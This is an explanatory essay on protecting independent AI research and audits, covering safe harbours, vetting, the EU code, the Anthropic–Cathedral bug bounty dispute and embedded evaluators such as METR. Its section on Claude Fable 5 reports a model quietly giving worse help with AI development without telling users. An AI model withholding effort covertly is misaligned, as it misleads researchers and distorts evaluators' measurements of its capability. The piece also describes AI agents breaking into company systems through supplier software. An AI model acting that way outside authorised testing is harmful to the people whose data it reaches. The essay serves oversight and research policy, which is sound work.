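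When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it emailed users who had asked about the model's hidden reasoning and threatened to withdraw their access. One of them, Marco Figueroa, managed a bug bounty for AI flaws at Mozilla. Earlier that year, OpenAI had told a court that the *New York Times* paid someone to hack ChatGPT, because the newspaper had used prompts that broke OpenAI's terms to obtain copies of its articles. The newspaper replied that it had simply used the product to look for evidence of copying.

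These cases show that the risk is real, but not how common it is. Longpre et al. based their wider observations on informal discussions with colleagues, not a survey, and there is no record of research that people decided not to do. They report that many researchers wait to see what happens to the first person who tries a new kind of test. Others choose milder topics, or share sensitive findings only with personal contacts, so fewer people can check the work.

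### The two promises of a safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to make two commitments. The first, a legal safe harbour, would protect good-faith researchers from legal action if they follow the company's vulnerability disclosure policy. The second, a technical safe harbour, would protect researchers' accounts from suspension. A researcher would need both, because legal protection alone would not stop her from losing access to a model her other projects depend on.

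In return, researchers must design their tests to avoid harming people, use what they learn mainly to improve safety, and report flaws according to the company's rules. Longpre and colleagues took these conditions from the Justice Department's definition of good-faith security research and extended them to tests for any unwanted behaviour that a usage policy normally forbids people to elicit. Under their proposal, a test for racial bias could therefore qualify for protection as easily as a test for leaked passwords.

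In the log probability study, Carlini's team tested only the commercial models for which they had advance permission. With a standing safe harbour from each provider, they could have checked other companies' models without negotiating first.

Even a generous promise not to sue binds only the company that makes it. If an auditor extracts a stranger's address or an author's book from a model, the provider can't waive that person's rights. The duty to avoid harm therefore matters most in tests of memorised text and leaked logs, where the people at risk have no part in the agreement.

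Companies already had programmes that gave selected researchers access. Longpre and colleagues consider them a poor substitute because they were underfunded, represented few communities, and let companies favour researchers who shared their values. There was also a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped applicants get in, and those without connections sometimes got no reply.

### Impostors and outside vetting

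An obvious objection is that distillers would pose as researchers, as the fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's education and security research programmes suggest.

The objection is weak against the legal promise. A company that trains a rival product on the answers isn't doing good-faith research, so it would lose the protection once anyone established the facts. Even without the promise, a provider would have trouble suing a foreign company that used false accounts. The promise to protect accounts is harder to defend, because the provider has to decide whom to trust before it knows how they will use the answers.

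Longpre and colleagues suggest that providers let trusted universities or nonprofits decide which researchers get access. Providers would then no longer pick their own critics, and an impostor would have to deceive an institution that can check a person's employment and past work. Alternatively, a provider could keep control of accounts but offer a transparent way to appeal a suspension. Appeals would help people whom no institution will vouch for, though a researcher might lose weeks of work waiting for an answer.

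Under the EU's Digital Services Act, national regulators rather than the platforms already vet researchers who want data from the largest social media platforms. But applicants must belong to a research organisation, so a similar rule for AI would have excluded Southen.

Limiting the number of requests each vetted account can send would reduce the harm from vetting mistakes. Many audits need few requests. Gao and colleagues needed about 250 answers to compare an API with a reference copy, and the fairness audit described earlier needs 1,506 decisions. If the limit were 10,000 requests, the 13 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to MiniMax would have required 1,300 accounts, each obtained by deceiving the vetters. Larger studies, such as one on the scale of the 250 million prompts that experts sent for the news publishers suing OpenAI, would need special permission.

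### What changed after 2024

American copyright law offered one possible route to protection. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits getting around technical locks on copyrighted works, but the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years. In October 2024, the Librarian refused one for research into bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The Copyright Office had advised that the research was important but that the obstacles came from the platforms' control over their services, such as their power to close accounts, and not from Section 1201. The office suggested that Congress or other agencies might be better placed to act.

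In January 2026, HackerOne addressed the contract problem more directly by publishing a model safe harbour for AI research. An organisation that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing as authorised, refrain from legal action, waive conflicting terms of service to a limited extent, and support the researcher if someone else makes a claim. The safe harbour covers only systems the organisation owns or controls. Adoption is voluntary, so it helps a researcher only if the provider she wants to study has adopted it.

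The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to the 2024 proposal. Providers that sign its safety and security chapter promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models. Where available, this includes the models' reasoning and the versions with the fewest safeguards. There is an exception for models similar to ones already shown to be safe. Signatories also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators for testing the models or publishing the results.

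The evaluators' duties resemble those in the safe-harbour proposal. They may not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public, or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the provider's disclosure procedure, which can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days (six weeks), about half the usual 90 days.

The code still leaves many audits unprotected. It covers systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model, so it does little for a customer who suspects that a reseller has swapped models. The provider sets the criteria for choosing evaluators and must admit an "adequate" number of them, which is open to interpretation. Signing the code is also voluntary, and Meta declined to sign.

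### The dispute between Anthropic and Cathedral

In October 2026, the cybersecurity startup Cathedral reported that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems under the company's bug bounty programme. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) summarises a draft of Cathedral's report that the *Washington Post* reviewed. The agents took less than 12 hours to find routes to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. They got in through flaws in business software that Anthropic uses but did not write.

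Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including business contact details and some basic user account records. It said they had not reached users' conversations, source code or model weights. But it accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done, and of exaggerating what the findings meant for national security.

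Cathedral said in its defence that it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum, in line with good practice in security research, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). In its draft report, Cathedral presented the break-in as a warning to every American company that ordinary office software can expose even the most advanced organisations. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed the report at the newspaper's request, thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He said that outside software is a difficult risk for everyone, but that Anthropic could have managed it better.

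Both sides had reasons to slant their accounts. Cathedral sells security tools to government and business, and publicity about a dramatic break-in helps it advertise them. According to Yildirim, one of its founders, Gavin Kliger, was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's falling-out with Anthropic. Anthropic had an interest in making the intrusion sound minor.

Anthropic can authorise tests of its own systems, but not of a supplier's product or of other customers' data held in it. Under HackerOne's model text, too, Anthropic's promise would cover only the systems it owns or controls. Cathedral spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software before its agents turned to the suppliers' tools, so its permission was least certain for the part of the research that succeeded.

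The amount of data accessed also matters. A researcher has to see some payroll data to prove that a route leads to it, but probably not much. Neither company has published a record of which files the agents opened, so outsiders can't judge whether "minimum" is a fair description.

Anthropic's complaint about incomplete disclosure is the most serious one if it is true. A company that lets outsiders test its defences needs to know everything they touched, so that it can close every route and warn anyone affected. A researcher who leaves things out fails in a basic duty, even if the flaw is real and the intention good. Anthropic could check the disclosure at least in part, because its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral came forward, according to 凤凰网, which also reports that Anthropic cut off access the same day.

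The accusation also exposes a weakness in bug bounty safe harbours: the company under test usually decides whether the researcher kept the rules. A neutral organisation could compare Cathedral's logs with Anthropic's and publish only its verdict. This would protect researchers from a company that withdraws its promise after an embarrassing result, and companies from researchers who understate what they took.

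In most of the audits covered earlier, researchers bought access, sent requests through the normal interface and measured the responses. They never entered a company's internal systems.

### Help that Claude Fable 5 quietly withheld

A provider can also obstruct research without closing an account. In June 2026, Anthropic decided to limit some of the help that Claude Fable 5 gave with AI development, without telling the user. Critics objected that this would also affect safety research.

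The objection is strong because safety researchers do much of the same work as other AI developers. They train small models to see how a fault arises, write software to run evaluations, and test changes to training methods. If Claude openly refuses to help with an experiment, the researcher can switch to another model, but if it quietly gives her worse help, she may conclude that her idea was wrong.

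Hidden limits also distort measurements of the model itself. Suppose an evaluator tests how much Claude could speed up AI research. If the limits apply to her test, the score reflects both the model's ability and the safeguard, and she can't separate the two. The model would then look less capable, and perhaps less dangerous, than it is without the safeguard.

Secrecy has some value to a provider, because a rival who is notified learns exactly which requests trigger the safeguard and can rephrase them more easily. But Anthropic accepted that risk when it chose to notify users whom Claude Fable flagged for suspected distillation. It could also notify users whose AI development requests trigger a safeguard, or at least researchers whom a university or nonprofit had vetted.

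### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies can avoid many of these problems by inviting evaluators in. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. For GPT-5, these groups examined subjects such as deception, laboratory planning and offensive cybersecurity. OpenAI describes the work as open-ended, with each group using its own methods.

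Both companies later went further. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced on October 15, 2026 that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from the nonprofit evaluator METR. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and named four organisations.

| | Ordinary customers | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
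| Who takes part | Anyone who passes the account checks | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| What they see | Answers, token counts and response times | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Whatever falls within each agreed scope |
| Who controls publication | The researcher, at the risk of breaking the terms | METR, but Anthropic can require redactions | The assessors, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

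METR's staff have Anthropic laptops and office space, and the company encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. Anthropic says it cannot make all its safety information public, because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It instead lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. It also works with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

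Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in predefined categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic decides what belongs in each category, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) points out.

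METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR writes that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report, a much broader power than the October announcement suggests. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up other AI developers. METR responded by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

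Readers of such a report have to take a lot on trust. An outside audit reveals much less about the company, but other people can often repeat it. Anyone with a dollar and a reference copy can check whether Gao's team was right about an API, but nobody outside Anthropic and METR can check the redacted evidence. METR says much of this evidence could support more than one interpretation, so a second opinion would have been useful.

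Researchers with this kind of access can still correct a company's public statements. In a public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR had read and which gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public wording was not false, since it matched the central estimate, but it made a borderline result sound settled, which researchers could not have discovered by querying Claude.

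### Independence and the people left out

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because a bank can't send its examiner home, whereas Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff for the job and is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges says an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

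Anthropic's standard is that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part fairly well, since donors fund it and its policy is to disclose any conflict of interest it can't remove. It less clearly meets the operational part, because companies supply it with model access and tokens for its research, and an evaluator that specialises in the most advanced models can't do much without them.

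METR cannot force Anthropic to do anything, as Gyges points out, but embedding evaluators is still useful. METR published an unwelcome comment on the company's August wording and told readers how much Anthropic had redacted. The arrangement provides information for as long as Anthropic tolerates it, but it gives the public much weaker protection against a company that decides to stop cooperating.

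Another concern is that both companies' lists include METR, so its blind spots affect both, although the overlap may make its findings easier to compare. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told a conference on the day of Anthropic's announcement that reviewers need expertise suited to the system they assess and that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. Repeating a test may require the model's weights. Evaluators may also have to test the software around the model, because a better setup can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

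Invited evaluators mostly study dangers that the companies consider serious, such as cyberattacks and models that deceive their developers. Uninvited researchers found the shared prompt caches, the unreliable resellers and the strangers' passwords in published logs. A writer looking for her novel in a model's training data, or a job applicant who suspects discrimination, is unlikely to be invited to run tests inside a company such as Anthropic. They still have to use ordinary accounts, whose terms of service may forbid the test.

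According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to propose ways for governments to help embedded evaluators by mid-December 2026. The proposals would cover who pays evaluators, what they may see and how they stay independent. Public funding would make evaluators less dependent on donors and companies. If governments also chose some of the evaluators, they could pick specialists in privacy, copyright and discrimination, whom a provider has less reason to invite.
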